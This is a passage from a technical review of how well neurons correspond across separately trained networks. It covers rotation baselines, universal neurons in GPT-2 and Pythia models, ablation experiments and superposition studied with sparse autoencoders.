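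With equal widths, $s$ is the fraction of neurons that the plan pairs, however poor the matches are, so even a value chosen for ResNet-18 doesn't measure the fraction of neurons that correspond. The elbow rule also has no fixed standard for a good match. For two identical layers, the cost is zero at every $s$, and for two layers whose neurons are all uncorrelated, the cost rises in a straight line. Neither curve has an elbow, so the rule can't distinguish complete correspondence from none.

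### Rotating one network's activations

In the rotation test, researchers randomly rotate one network's activations and match the neurons again. Suppose training always produced the same signals in a layer but spread them over the neurons along random axes. The rotation would then only replace one random set of axes with another, so it would not lower the expected match with the second network. If the match does fall, the two networks' axes must have something in common.

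A rotation preserves the length of every activation pattern and the distance between any two. The test rotates only the recorded activations, not the networks, so a lower match does not mean that a network with rotated axes would perform worse.

A network can sometimes tolerate the rotation with almost no loss of accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes an experiment with an AlexNet trained on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes. The researchers rotated the output of its last pooling layer, pool5, and retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation, but fewer of the rotated neurons had an interpretable role. By contrast, Brown and colleagues found severe damage when they rotated the sums before the nonlinearity. The pool5 outputs come after the nonlinearity, and the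 next layer begins with a weighted sum that can undo any rotation.

How much a random rotation lowers the match depends on the layer. If two networks have identical layers of uncorrelated, equally strong neurons, the match is perfect. After a random rotation of one layer, each new axis is a random mixture of all the old ones, and its best correlation with a neuron in the other network would average about 0.29 in a layer of 64 neurons and 0.13 in a layer of 512. In real layers, the correlations after rotation usually stay well above these values, because a few strong signals account for much of the activity and many rotated axes pick up some of them.

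Khosla and Williams introduced the test with gradual rotations. They drew a rotation $Q$ uniformly at random and applied $Q^\alpha$ to a layer, where $\alpha=0$ leaves the axes unchanged, $\alpha=1$ applies the whole rotation, and values in between turn the axes part of the way. They computed the soft matching score between the rotated layer and the corresponding layer of another network. For two ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the score was highest on the original axes and fell steadily as $\alpha$ grew, in both an early and a late layer.

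The same decline appeared between a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of the shared axes must therefore come from something more general than one architecture or one dataset. Khosla and Williams concluded that networks converge on similar, "though obviously not identical", axes.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this work to brain recordings and to convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found consistent axes between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. In their analysis, the original axes also needed fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring than alternative axes.

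The scoring method in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) controls for chance correlations more strictly than soft matching does. It pairs each neuron in the target network with the source neuron that correlates most strongly with it, whether positively or negatively. It then scores the pair by their correlation on inputs that weren't used to choose the partner, so a pair that correlated by luck on the first set of inputs will usually score low.

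De Varda and colleagues used this method and added a ceiling by searching for the rotation that gives the highest match. They compared this rotation with the original axes and with random ones. If two networks had exactly the same neurons, no rotation could improve on the original axes. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes came much closer to this ceiling in the earlier work on convolutional networks than in language models. This supports neuron-level correspondence in vision networks, but the measure is relative, and the best rotation could itself match the other network only moderately well.

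### The rotation test at every matched share

A whole-layer score might hide differences among neurons, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the rotation test with partial matching. They applied a random rotation to a layer in one of the two ResNet-18 networks and recomputed the partial matching score for a range of values of $s$. Rotation lowered the score at every tested $s$ in every convolutional layer. They selected the best pairs separately with and without rotation, so even the few best-matched rotated axes matched less well than the few best-matched original neurons.

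This is clear evidence against arbitrary axes at all depths of a network trained on ImageNet. Together with the results from the smaller networks, it is hard to reconcile with the view that separate training runs share only subspaces. But it does not show that most neurons have a counterpart. Suppose two layers each have 100 neurons, and every rotated axis has a best correlation of 0.30 with the other network. In the first layer, ten neurons have a perfect counterpart and the other 90 do no better than rotated axes. In the second, every neuron has a best correlation of 0.37. The average best correlation is 0.37 in both layers.

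| Matched share $s$ | Ten perfect counterparts | All neurons at 0.37 | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Rotation lowers the score at every $s$ in both layers, although only a tenth of the neurons in the first layer have a counterpart and none in the second has a close one. The two layers would be indistinguishable at $s=1$, but they differ in how the drop changes with $s$. Kapoor and colleagues plot this change without analysing it. They conclude that networks converge at the level of single neurons, but the test supports this only for some neurons.

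De Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for the original axes over randomly rotated ones in language models. They matched coordinates of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block of the model reads and adds to, rather than neurons in the sense used elsewhere in this report. On 627 sentences, they matched a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others in their set. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs, so the difference is almost certainly real, but random axes still reached more than 90% of the same score.

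Of the 12 pairs, the two Pythia-160M models with different seeds had the highest match, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. Their higher match therefore came mostly from signals that a rotation preserves. Because little of the 0.30 correlation depends on the axes, it is weaker evidence of shared neurons than it may appear.

### Untrained networks as another baseline

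Part of the agreement may come from ReLU rather than training, and the rotation test does not separate the two. Even before training, a ReLU neuron gives zero on one side of a boundary and rises on the other, whereas a rotated axis mixes many such outputs and usually has no flat side. Neurons in two untrained layers might therefore match each other slightly better than they match rotated axes, because they have the same general shape. Running the rotation test on untrained networks would measure this effect.

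De Varda and colleagues ran the comparison with rotated axes on Pythia models at successive stages of training. Before training, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 and was not statistically significant. By the end of training, it had grown to 0.014. Training thus accounts for most of the shared axes in these models. The result can't be extended to vision networks, though, because no ReLU or similar function acts on the residual stream coordinate by coordinate.

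Brown and colleagues matched neurons one to one, without rotations, between ResNet20 networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 and averaged the result over the layers. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. They take this as evidence against the idea that training leads networks to the same neurons.

This finding and the rotation results can both be true. The neurons of an untrained network probably respond mostly to general properties of an image, such as brightness and contrast, so nearly any two of them correlate. Training replaces these responses with more specific ones, which lowers the correlation between two neurons unless they happen to specialise in the same way. A rotation preserves the layer's strong common signals, so comparing the original and rotated axes largely removes their effect, while comparing trained and untrained networks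 does not. The rotation test is therefore the better baseline for the narrow question of whether trained networks share axes. Brown and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to attribute a high average correlation to training.

### Accuracy and shared axes

Networks might share axes because some axes make a task easier. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs, a small convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to classify images while either raising or lowering one layer's soft matching score with the same layer of a reference network.

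After 20 epochs, the networks trained to match the reference classified more accurately than those trained to differ from it. This held for every layer, with a wider gap for deeper ones. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the result as suggesting that nonlinear functions such as ReLU make some axes more useful than others, which fits Yamins and Nayebi's argument about the kinks in ReLU outputs.

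However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the axes. A network can also lower its soft matching score by dropping the reference network's signals, some of which are presumably useful for classification, so either change could explain the loss of accuracy. A penalty that lowered the score while holding a rotation-invariant measure such as CKA constant would separate the two explanations.

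## Universal neurons in language models

De Varda and colleagues compared the residual stream, but a language model's neurons are in its fully connected layers. Gurnee et al. had already looked for counterparts among these neurons, using semi-matching with a rotated baseline. They scored each neuron separately rather than whole layers, so they could count the neurons that have a counterpart.

They used copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers at Stanford had trained these copies in two sizes, from five seeds each, and Gurnee et al. label the seeds a to e. GPT-2 small has 12 fully connected layers of 3,072 neurons (36,864 in total), and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 (98,304 in total). At each token, a fully connected layer reads the residual stream $x$ and adds the following to it:

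$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}.$$

A neuron consists of one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, its bias and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The nonlinearity σ is GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU. It turns an input of 3 into 2.996 and an input of −3 into −0.004. Every activation vector has one entry for each of 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

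### Excess correlation

For each neuron in network a, Gurnee et al. found the highest correlation with any neuron in any layer of network b, then compared a with c, d and e in the same way. Several neurons in a could have the same best match. For GPT-2 medium, this requires computing about 39 billion correlations.

A best match among 98,304 candidates needs a baseline, so the score subtracts the best correlation that the same neuron reaches with randomly mixed activations:

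$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j\in N(m)}\rho^{a,m}_{i,j}-\max_{j\in N_R(m)}\bar\rho^{a,m}_{i,j}\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other networks, $N(m)$ contains the neurons of network $m$, and $\rho^{a,m}_{i,j}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of network $a$ and neuron $j$ of network $m$. $N_R(m)$ contains the mixed axes, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with one of them. The result, $\varrho_i$, is the excess correlation of neuron $i$. Gurnee et al. call a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5.

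The paper makes the mixed axes by multiplying each layer's activations by a square matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, so each new axis is a random weighted sum of all the neurons in that layer. The paper calls this an approximate rotation, since the matrix's rows are only nearly perpendicular and differ in length. These differences should hardly matter here, because correlation ignores length and each row points in a uniformly random direction, as a row of a true random rotation would.

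Suppose a neuron's best correlations with the four other networks are 0.85, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.75, and its best correlations with the mixed axes are 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The averages are 0.825 and 0.25, so the excess is 0.575 and the neuron is universal. A neuron that averages 0.90 would fail if the mixed axes averaged 0.45, even though it has a close counterpart in every network. This can happen when the neuron follows a signal so strong that most random mixtures of the layer pick it up. Universal neurons are only those that match individual neurons in the other networks much better than they match arbitrary axes.

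Because the score is an average, a neuron could also pass with near-perfect counterparts in three networks and none in the fourth. This seems uncommon. A universal neuron's best correlation was on average 0.105 higher in the most similar network than in the least similar one. The average gap for all neurons was only 0.049, and Gurnee et al. conclude that the correlations vary relatively little between networks. That average still allows for some features that only some training runs find, since 6% of neurons could have a gap of 0.8 without raising it above 0.049. Even so, comparing five seeds lets researchers measure how much a neuron's correlations vary between networks, which was not possible with the two AlexNets compared in 2015.

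### How many neurons pass

Gurnee et al. tested two sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI. The numbers below for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are calculated from the published shares and the model sizes.

| Model | Neurons | Share above 0.5 | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
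| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

The paper reports 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but 1,253 of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The version published in June 2024 repeats the 1.23% figure, which would correspond to about 1,209 neurons. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

The result for GPT-2 small surprised Gurnee et al. They suggest that the number of universal neurons may fall as models grow, and they connect this with earlier evidence that larger models have fewer neurons that can be explained well in plain language. They leave the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

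Model size alone can't explain the differences in the share of universal neurons that Gurnee et al. found. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, in the same number of layers, yet its share is less than a third as high and almost equal to that of GPT-2 medium. Something else about GPT-2 small must contribute, possibly duplication. Gurnee et al. found that neurons within GPT-2 small have more similar weights than neurons within either of the other two models. If a model has five near-copies of a feature that every seed learns, all five can count as universal.

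The threshold affects the count of universal neurons at least as much as the choice of model does. Gurnee et al. state that there is no principled threshold, and their published version adds a plot of how the count changes with it. In their January 2024 preprint, they took the 1–5% as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. In the published version, they conclude only that 1–5% of neurons "pass a certain threshold". The later conclusion is better, because a neuron that misses the threshold with an excess correlation of 0.45 still has much in common with its partner.

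A neuron's best match in the other network was usually at a similar depth. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so one training run could in principle compute a feature in layer 5 and another could compute it in layer 9. The matches therefore suggest that neurons specialise by depth. Gurnee et al. propose comparing only nearby layers in larger models to save computation.

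### What sets universal neurons apart

Gurnee et al. ranked each universal neuron against the other neurons in its layer. Universal neurons typically have large weights, which Gurnee et al. take as a sign of importance because weight decay penalizes large weights. These neurons also have a strongly negative bias, so the input to GELU is negative on most tokens and the neuron is active on few of them.

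That sum also has a far higher skew and kurtosis in universal neurons than in most others. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variance comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons are close to both values. For comparison, a signal that equals 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of 98. One would expect high skew and kurtosis from a neuron that responds to a single feature, whereas a sum of many unrelated features tends towards a normal distribution.

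The score may exaggerate this contrast. Mixing thousands of neurons dilutes a rare spike, so random axes should correlate weakly with a rarely active neuron, and little is subtracted from its score. A neuron that is active most of the time has more in common with random mixtures of the layer, so more is subtracted. Consistent with this, the most frequently active neurons had small excess correlations. They were mostly in the first quarter of the network, and nearly all of them had input and output weights pointing in almost opposite directions, which Gurnee et al. could not fully explain. Some of them may have better counterparts than their scores suggest.

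Gurnee et al. then sorted universal neurons into families. They inspected many by hand and wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which labels every token yes or no (does it contain a digit, for example). A test succeeds to the extent that the labels account for the neuron's variance:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

Here $v$ is the activation vector, $y$ holds the labels, and β is the share of tokens labelled yes. If a neuron outputs 4, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens and only the first has the label, the variance is 2.75 across all four tokens and averages 0.67 within the two groups, weighted by group size. The label therefore explains 76% of the variance.

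In the most common family, each neuron responds to one particular word or part of a word. These unigram neurons include alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Universal alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 English letters. Neurons in another family respond to the previous token. For example, one is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Context neurons respond to a whole kind of text, such as medical abstracts. Unigram neurons lie mainly in the first two layers and previous-token neurons mostly in layers 4 to 6, which fits the finding on depth.

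Many unigram neurons appear to have duplicates, but neurons for the same word sometimes respond differently to its variants. A common word can have four tokens, with or without a capital letter and a preceding space. Very few universal neurons were duplicates in their weights. Gurnee et al. see this as support for two ideas, that the apparent duplicates differ on rarer features and that they compute the same feature with independent errors that later layers average out.

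### Roles defined by output weights

Universal neurons in the later layers share a role across networks as well as responding to the same inputs. A language model's final step multiplies the residual stream by a table with one row per token, which gives every possible next token a score. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this table shows which tokens the neuron promotes. These results can be compared across all five networks without first matching up the tokens, because the networks number them the same way.

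Gurnee et al. found that almost all universal neurons in later layers affect a recognisable set of tokens. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons instead lower the probability of a set of tokens, and they tend to be active when the next token belongs to that set. Gurnee et al. suspect that suppression neurons correct predictions that are plausible but uncertain. From about halfway through the network, neurons that promote tokens become more common with each layer, until suppression neurons abruptly become more numerous at the very end. This pattern was nearly the same in all five GPT-2 medium networks and also appeared in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The correspondence is between populations of neurons, and it can hold even if few individual neurons match one to one.

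A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium affects how certain the model's predictions are. Its weights are the 15th largest in the network, but its output weights make less difference between the token scores than any other neuron's. The neuron acts through layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the final step. A large output in a direction that has little direct effect on the scores raises the standard deviation and so shrinks all the scores together. If two candidate words have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and halving the scores changes these to 73% and 27%. When Gurnee et al. forced the neuron to larger values, the predictions became less certain and the ranking of the correct token hardly moved. GPT-2 small has a neuron with the same role, along with a partner that has the opposite effect.

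### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small networks through training. They examined them after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which are a quarter, half and three quarters of the full run. They used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and they computed the excess correlation separately for each pair of networks without averaging. Network a therefore has four sets of universal neurons, one for each of b, c, d and e. These are the average shares from the first version of their paper:

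| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Raising the cutoff by 0.1 cuts the share of universal neurons by at least half, whereas 200,000 more training steps increase it by only about a fifth. Most of the universal neurons already existed at the first checkpoint, so the data show how the group grows but not how it first forms. Studying its formation would require checkpoints from the first quarter of training.

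The 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee et al. found for finished GPT-2 small networks, but the two groups used different tests and different text, so the difference doesn't mean that universal neurons disappear in the last quarter of training. The original test averages a neuron's excess correlations over four pairs of networks, while the 5.71% comes from testing each pair separately. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.475 and fails the original test, but it counts as universal in one of the four pairs.

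More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Persistence exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lowest in the early middle of the network. If membership were random, only about 5% would persist, so this is strong evidence that the same neurons stay aligned. But the group changes more than its slow growth in the table suggests. If 80% of the neurons universal at 100,000 steps remained so, they would make up 3.8 percentage points of the 5.56% at 200,000, and the other 1.8 points would be newly universal neurons. Some of these changes must come from neurons that cross the cutoff by a small margin.

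### Removing universal neurons

A neuron can match across networks and still contribute little to the output. To test this, Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of chosen neurons to zero while the model ran, which researchers call zero ablation, and measured the rise in loss. They also measured the change in the predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{x}P_t(x)\log\frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)},$$

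where $P_t(x)$ and $Q_t(x)$ are the probabilities of next token $x$ at position $t$ before and after the ablation, and $T$ is the set of positions. It is 0 if nothing changes. If a prediction of 90% for one word and 10% for another becomes an even split, it is 0.37.

They report that removing all neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all non-universal neurons "produces minimal change across all checkpoints and models". They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

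The first version of the paper doesn't state how many neurons this involved. The shares in the table above imply the following numbers out of 36,864:

| Training steps | Universal neurons | Non-universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 1,750 | about 35,120 |
| 200,000 | about 2,050 | about 34,810 |
| 300,000 | about 2,100 | about 34,760 |

On a literal reading, the researchers switched off at least 94% of the neurons in all 12 layers at once, and the model's predictions barely changed. That would leave an average of 175 working neurons per layer out of 3,072.

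This is very hard to believe. Weight decay shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, so training would have had to leave most of the weights in neurons that do almost nothing. The method also makes a small effect less likely. A universal neuron's output is already close to zero on most tokens, so zeroing it there changes little. Non-universal neurons are active more often, and zeroing them also removes their average output, which later layers have adapted to. Removing the average output of more than 34,000 neurons could disturb the model on its own.

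The results and the appendix headings refer to all non-universal neurons, and the text gives neither a sample size nor a rule for drawing a sample. But the description of the method could also mean that Nandan and colleagues compared the universal neurons with a "control" group of non-universal ones, perhaps of the same size. Removing about 2,100 ordinary neurons might well have little effect. The paper also doesn't specify which of a network's four sets of universal neurons they removed. The choice affects which neurons count as universal, since a neuron can have a match in network b but none in network c.

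The claim about non-universal neurons therefore shouldn't be accepted as written, but the experiment gives some support to a weaker claim, that a universal neuron matters more than a typical neuron. Even that difference may come more from universal neurons' larger weights than from their having counterparts in other networks, because neurons with large weights write more into the residual stream. A better control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similar weights from the same layers, and replace each neuron's output with its average instead of zero.

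Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons one layer at a time, and removing the universal neurons of the first layer did far more damage than removing those of any later layer. This is plausible because the first layer contains many unigram neurons, whose output every later layer receives. But the first layer may contain more universal neurons, so the result doesn't show that each one is especially important. Removing the non-universal neurons of a single layer had minor and often negligible effects. This is easier to believe than the same result for the whole network, because the other 11 layers keep all their neurons.

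### Comparison with AlexNet and with larger models

The 1–5% figure for universal neurons in language models and the 2015 figure of 35% for matched convolutional neurons in AlexNet measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that language models share far fewer neurons.

Li and colleagues required a correlation above 0.5, whereas Gurnee et al. required a correlation at least 0.5 above the baseline. If the baseline from rotated axes is 0.2, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.6 passes in AlexNet but fails in GPT-2. This difference can greatly change the share of neurons that pass. If the baseline were 0.1 for every neuron, the AlexNet criterion would correspond to an excess correlation of 0.4, and about 11% of neurons in GPT-2 small would pass by Nandan and colleagues' count. Nobody has published the baseline for the 2015 networks, so their results can't be converted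 to the GPT-2 criterion.

The number of candidate partners also differs. An AlexNet neuron had between 96 and 384, all in the same layer of one other network. A neuron in GPT-2 medium had 98,304 in each of four networks, which raises both its best correlation and the baseline. The 2015 result required a match in one network, while the GPT-2 score averages over four. Image positions and tokens are also different kinds of input, so a correlation of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both. The rotation tests on vision networks use a baseline, but they score whole layers and give no share of matched neurons to compare.

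The language models in these experiments are also small by current standards. Gurnee et al. say the main obstacle to using larger ones is the cost of training several models from different seeds and computing all the correlations. A brief literature search found no measurement of matching neurons across seeds in larger or newer language models. Dravid and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes models with up to 30 billion parameters, but it pairs models from different families.

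*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of separately trained models. The predictions became similar early in training and then diverged sharply. In larger models they slowly converged again, and did so faster as size increased, but in the smaller ones they never did. If the guess about universal neurons is right, larger models would agree more in their predictions while sharing a smaller fraction of their neurons. Both could be true, because networks can compute similar functions with different neurons, but testing this would require measuring both in the same models.

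## Superposition: shared features on different neurons

Gurnee et al. counted only 1–5% of the neurons in their language models as universal, but the remaining neurons may still represent the same features in every network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must take part in several features. Two networks can then spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, which leaves few neurons with a close counterpart.

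### Three features in two neurons

Suppose features A, B and C each occur independently in 1% of inputs, always at strength 1. A layer with two neurons could represent A and B and drop C. It can keep all three if one neuron outputs A − B and the other outputs C (assuming neurons can have negative outputs). The first neuron is positive when only A occurs and negative when only B occurs. A and B cancel out when they occur together, but that happens in only one input in 10,000. If each feature occurred in half of all inputs, A and B would cancel in a quarter of them, so superposition works well only for features that occur rarely.

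A second network might put A and C on the same neuron instead, so that its neurons output A − C and B. The correlations between the two networks' neurons are:

| | A − C | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A − B** | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| **C** | −0.71 | 0 |

The best one-to-one matching has an average correlation of 0.25, although both networks represent exactly the same features.

No linear map turns one pair of neurons into the other, unlike in the earlier sum-and-difference example. The best weighted sums of the first network's neurons explain 75% of the variance of A − C and 50% of the variance of B. A − B − C and its multiples are the only signals that both pairs can produce as weighted sums. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a linear map between the layers.

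Recovering the features takes a nonlinear step, which a sparse autoencoder can learn. It computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ holds the layer's activations on one input, $z$ holds the strengths of the features, and $\hat x$ is a reconstruction of $x$. The list $z$ is usually several times longer than $x$, but a penalty or the nonlinearity σ keeps most of its entries at zero. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in which one feature moves the layer's activations.

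For the first network in the example, an autoencoder can apply ReLU to the first neuron, its negative, and the second neuron. The three outputs equal features A, B and C, except when A and B overlap. A similar autoencoder recovers the same features from the second network, and the matched features correlate at about 0.99.

### Hidden matches in toy networks

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, turned this idea into a general argument. They assume that two networks have the same uncorrelated features with equal variance, and that each neuron is a weighted sum of them. If $a_{fi}$ is the weight of feature $f$ in neuron $i$ of the first network, $b_{fj}$ is the same for neuron $j$ of the second, and each neuron's weights form a list of length 1, the correlation between the two neurons is

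$$r_{ij}=\sum_f a_{fi}\,b_{fj}.$$

The correlation therefore measures how much the two neurons' weights overlap. If one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, with equal weights, each neuron shares only one feature with its best partner and correlates with it at 0.5. A one-to-one matching reaches an average of 1 only if the two networks have the same weights up to a reordering. (Longon and colleagues also allow sign flips, but a flipped neuron would correlate at −1 under their formula.)

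They then show that perfect recovery of the features would raise the matching score to 1. The result requires inputs with few active features, a method that recovers the features exactly, and weights that nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector of feature strengths. It also assumes that the networks share their features, so it shows how large the effect of superposition could be but doesn't measure the effect in trained networks.

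To test the argument, Longon and colleagues built toy networks with known features. Each input had 64 features, and each feature had a 10% chance of taking a random value between 0 and 1 and was otherwise zero. They trained the networks to reconstruct these features through a layer of 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons. The loss weighted errors on some features up to about nine times as heavily as errors on others, to imitate a world in which some features matter more. They trained two networks of each width from different seeds.

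Because the networks were simple, Longon and colleagues could tell from the weights which features each neuron represented. They selected the features that both networks in a pair represented well and compared how the neurons combined them. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5, so ReLU alone was not enough to make both networks arrange their features in the same way.

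Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 features on each network and compared soft matching scores, which extend one-to-one matching to layers of different sizes. With 16 and 32 neurons, the scores rose sharply when autoencoder features replaced the neurons. The score approached 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features. With eight neurons, the same replacement lowered the score, possibly because the two networks represented few of the same features. They show the sizes of these changes only in charts.

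At all three widths, the autoencoder features also correlated more strongly with the true features than the neurons did. The toy experiment is therefore good evidence that superposition can hide shared features. It gives little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary networks, whose true features nobody knows.

### ResNet50 and a vision transformer

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each from two seeds and fitted autoencoders to a middle layer and a deep layer. The soft matching score changed as follows when autoencoder features replaced neurons:

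| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | fell | rose |
| ViT-B/16 | rose | rose by more |

As with the toy networks, the paper gives the sizes only in charts. Its explanation is that deeper layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are more suitable for superposition. The middle layer of ResNet50 may already represent its features on separate neurons, in which case the autoencoder would mostly add errors. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and a poorly trained autoencoder could produce the same drop.

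The score could also rise for other reasons. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might build new features instead of separating those the network uses. To control for the larger number of features and their sparsity, they matched an untrained autoencoder on one network with a trained one on the other. That pairing would probably score poorly in any case, and it doesn't measure how well two untrained autoencoders would match.

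Longon and colleagues also found that a linear map generally predicted one network's neurons better from the other network's autoencoder features than from its neurons. The three-feature example shows why this could happen, since A, B and C predict A − C perfectly and the first network's neurons don't. Using autoencoder features instead of neurons also raised the accuracy of predicting human brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16. But predicting one network's autoencoder features from the other's was worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron toy networks. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, this should have been the easiest prediction. Longon and colleagues attribute the result to reconstruction errors that accumulate across the two autoencoders.

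### Feature matching in language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared different language models, instead of copies trained from different seeds, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*). They ran each pair of models on the same text and matched each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

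They then removed features that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, and kept a pair only if its two features shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens. They also removed pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

For these pairs, they compared the geometry of the decoder directions, since two models can represent the same relations between features along different axes. One measure, SVCCA, drops the directions with little variance, finds the weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the paired features, and averages those correlations. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two Google language models, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. Another measure correlates the distances between features in one model with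 the corresponding distances in the other, and gave 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs.

The comparison with random pairs is convincing evidence that the models arrange some features in similar ways. But the scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation features raised the scores significantly. They conclude that many parts of the models' feature spaces are dissimilar, but leave open whether this is due to the models or the autoencoders. Strong activation correlations also don't guarantee a high score, because a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

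### A claim that features agree up to a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M that differ only in their seeds. McCann claims that separately trained transformers compute the same function, but that the axes of their residual streams differ by a random rotation. McCann, an independent researcher, summarised the work in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

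The test applies an autoencoder trained on one network to the activations of another. It measures the share of variance that the reconstruction explains,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\sum\|x-\bar x\|^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Across the seven places in the network that McCann tested, the mean scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, so the autoencoder was often worse than no model at all.

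McCann then found the rotation that brings the second network's activations closest to the first's on the same text. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every axis in place, was 31.99, compared with about 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The best reordering of the axes was only slightly closer to the rotation than the identity was.

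De Varda and colleagues' results for the residual stream are consistent with its axes being mostly arbitrary, although the small advantage they found for the original axes suggests that the rotations are not completely random. This arbitrariness doesn't extend to the neurons of the fully connected layers. If the residual stream rotates and a neuron's incoming weights rotate with it, the neuron's output stays the same, so a rotation of the residual stream can't explain why two networks' neurons fail to match.

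The high reconstruction scores are also weak evidence that the networks share features. In a smaller experiment on a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the network's activations, and the reconstruction scores were still between 0.94 and 0.98. A good score after rotation may therefore mean only that the rotation aligned the two networks' covariances.

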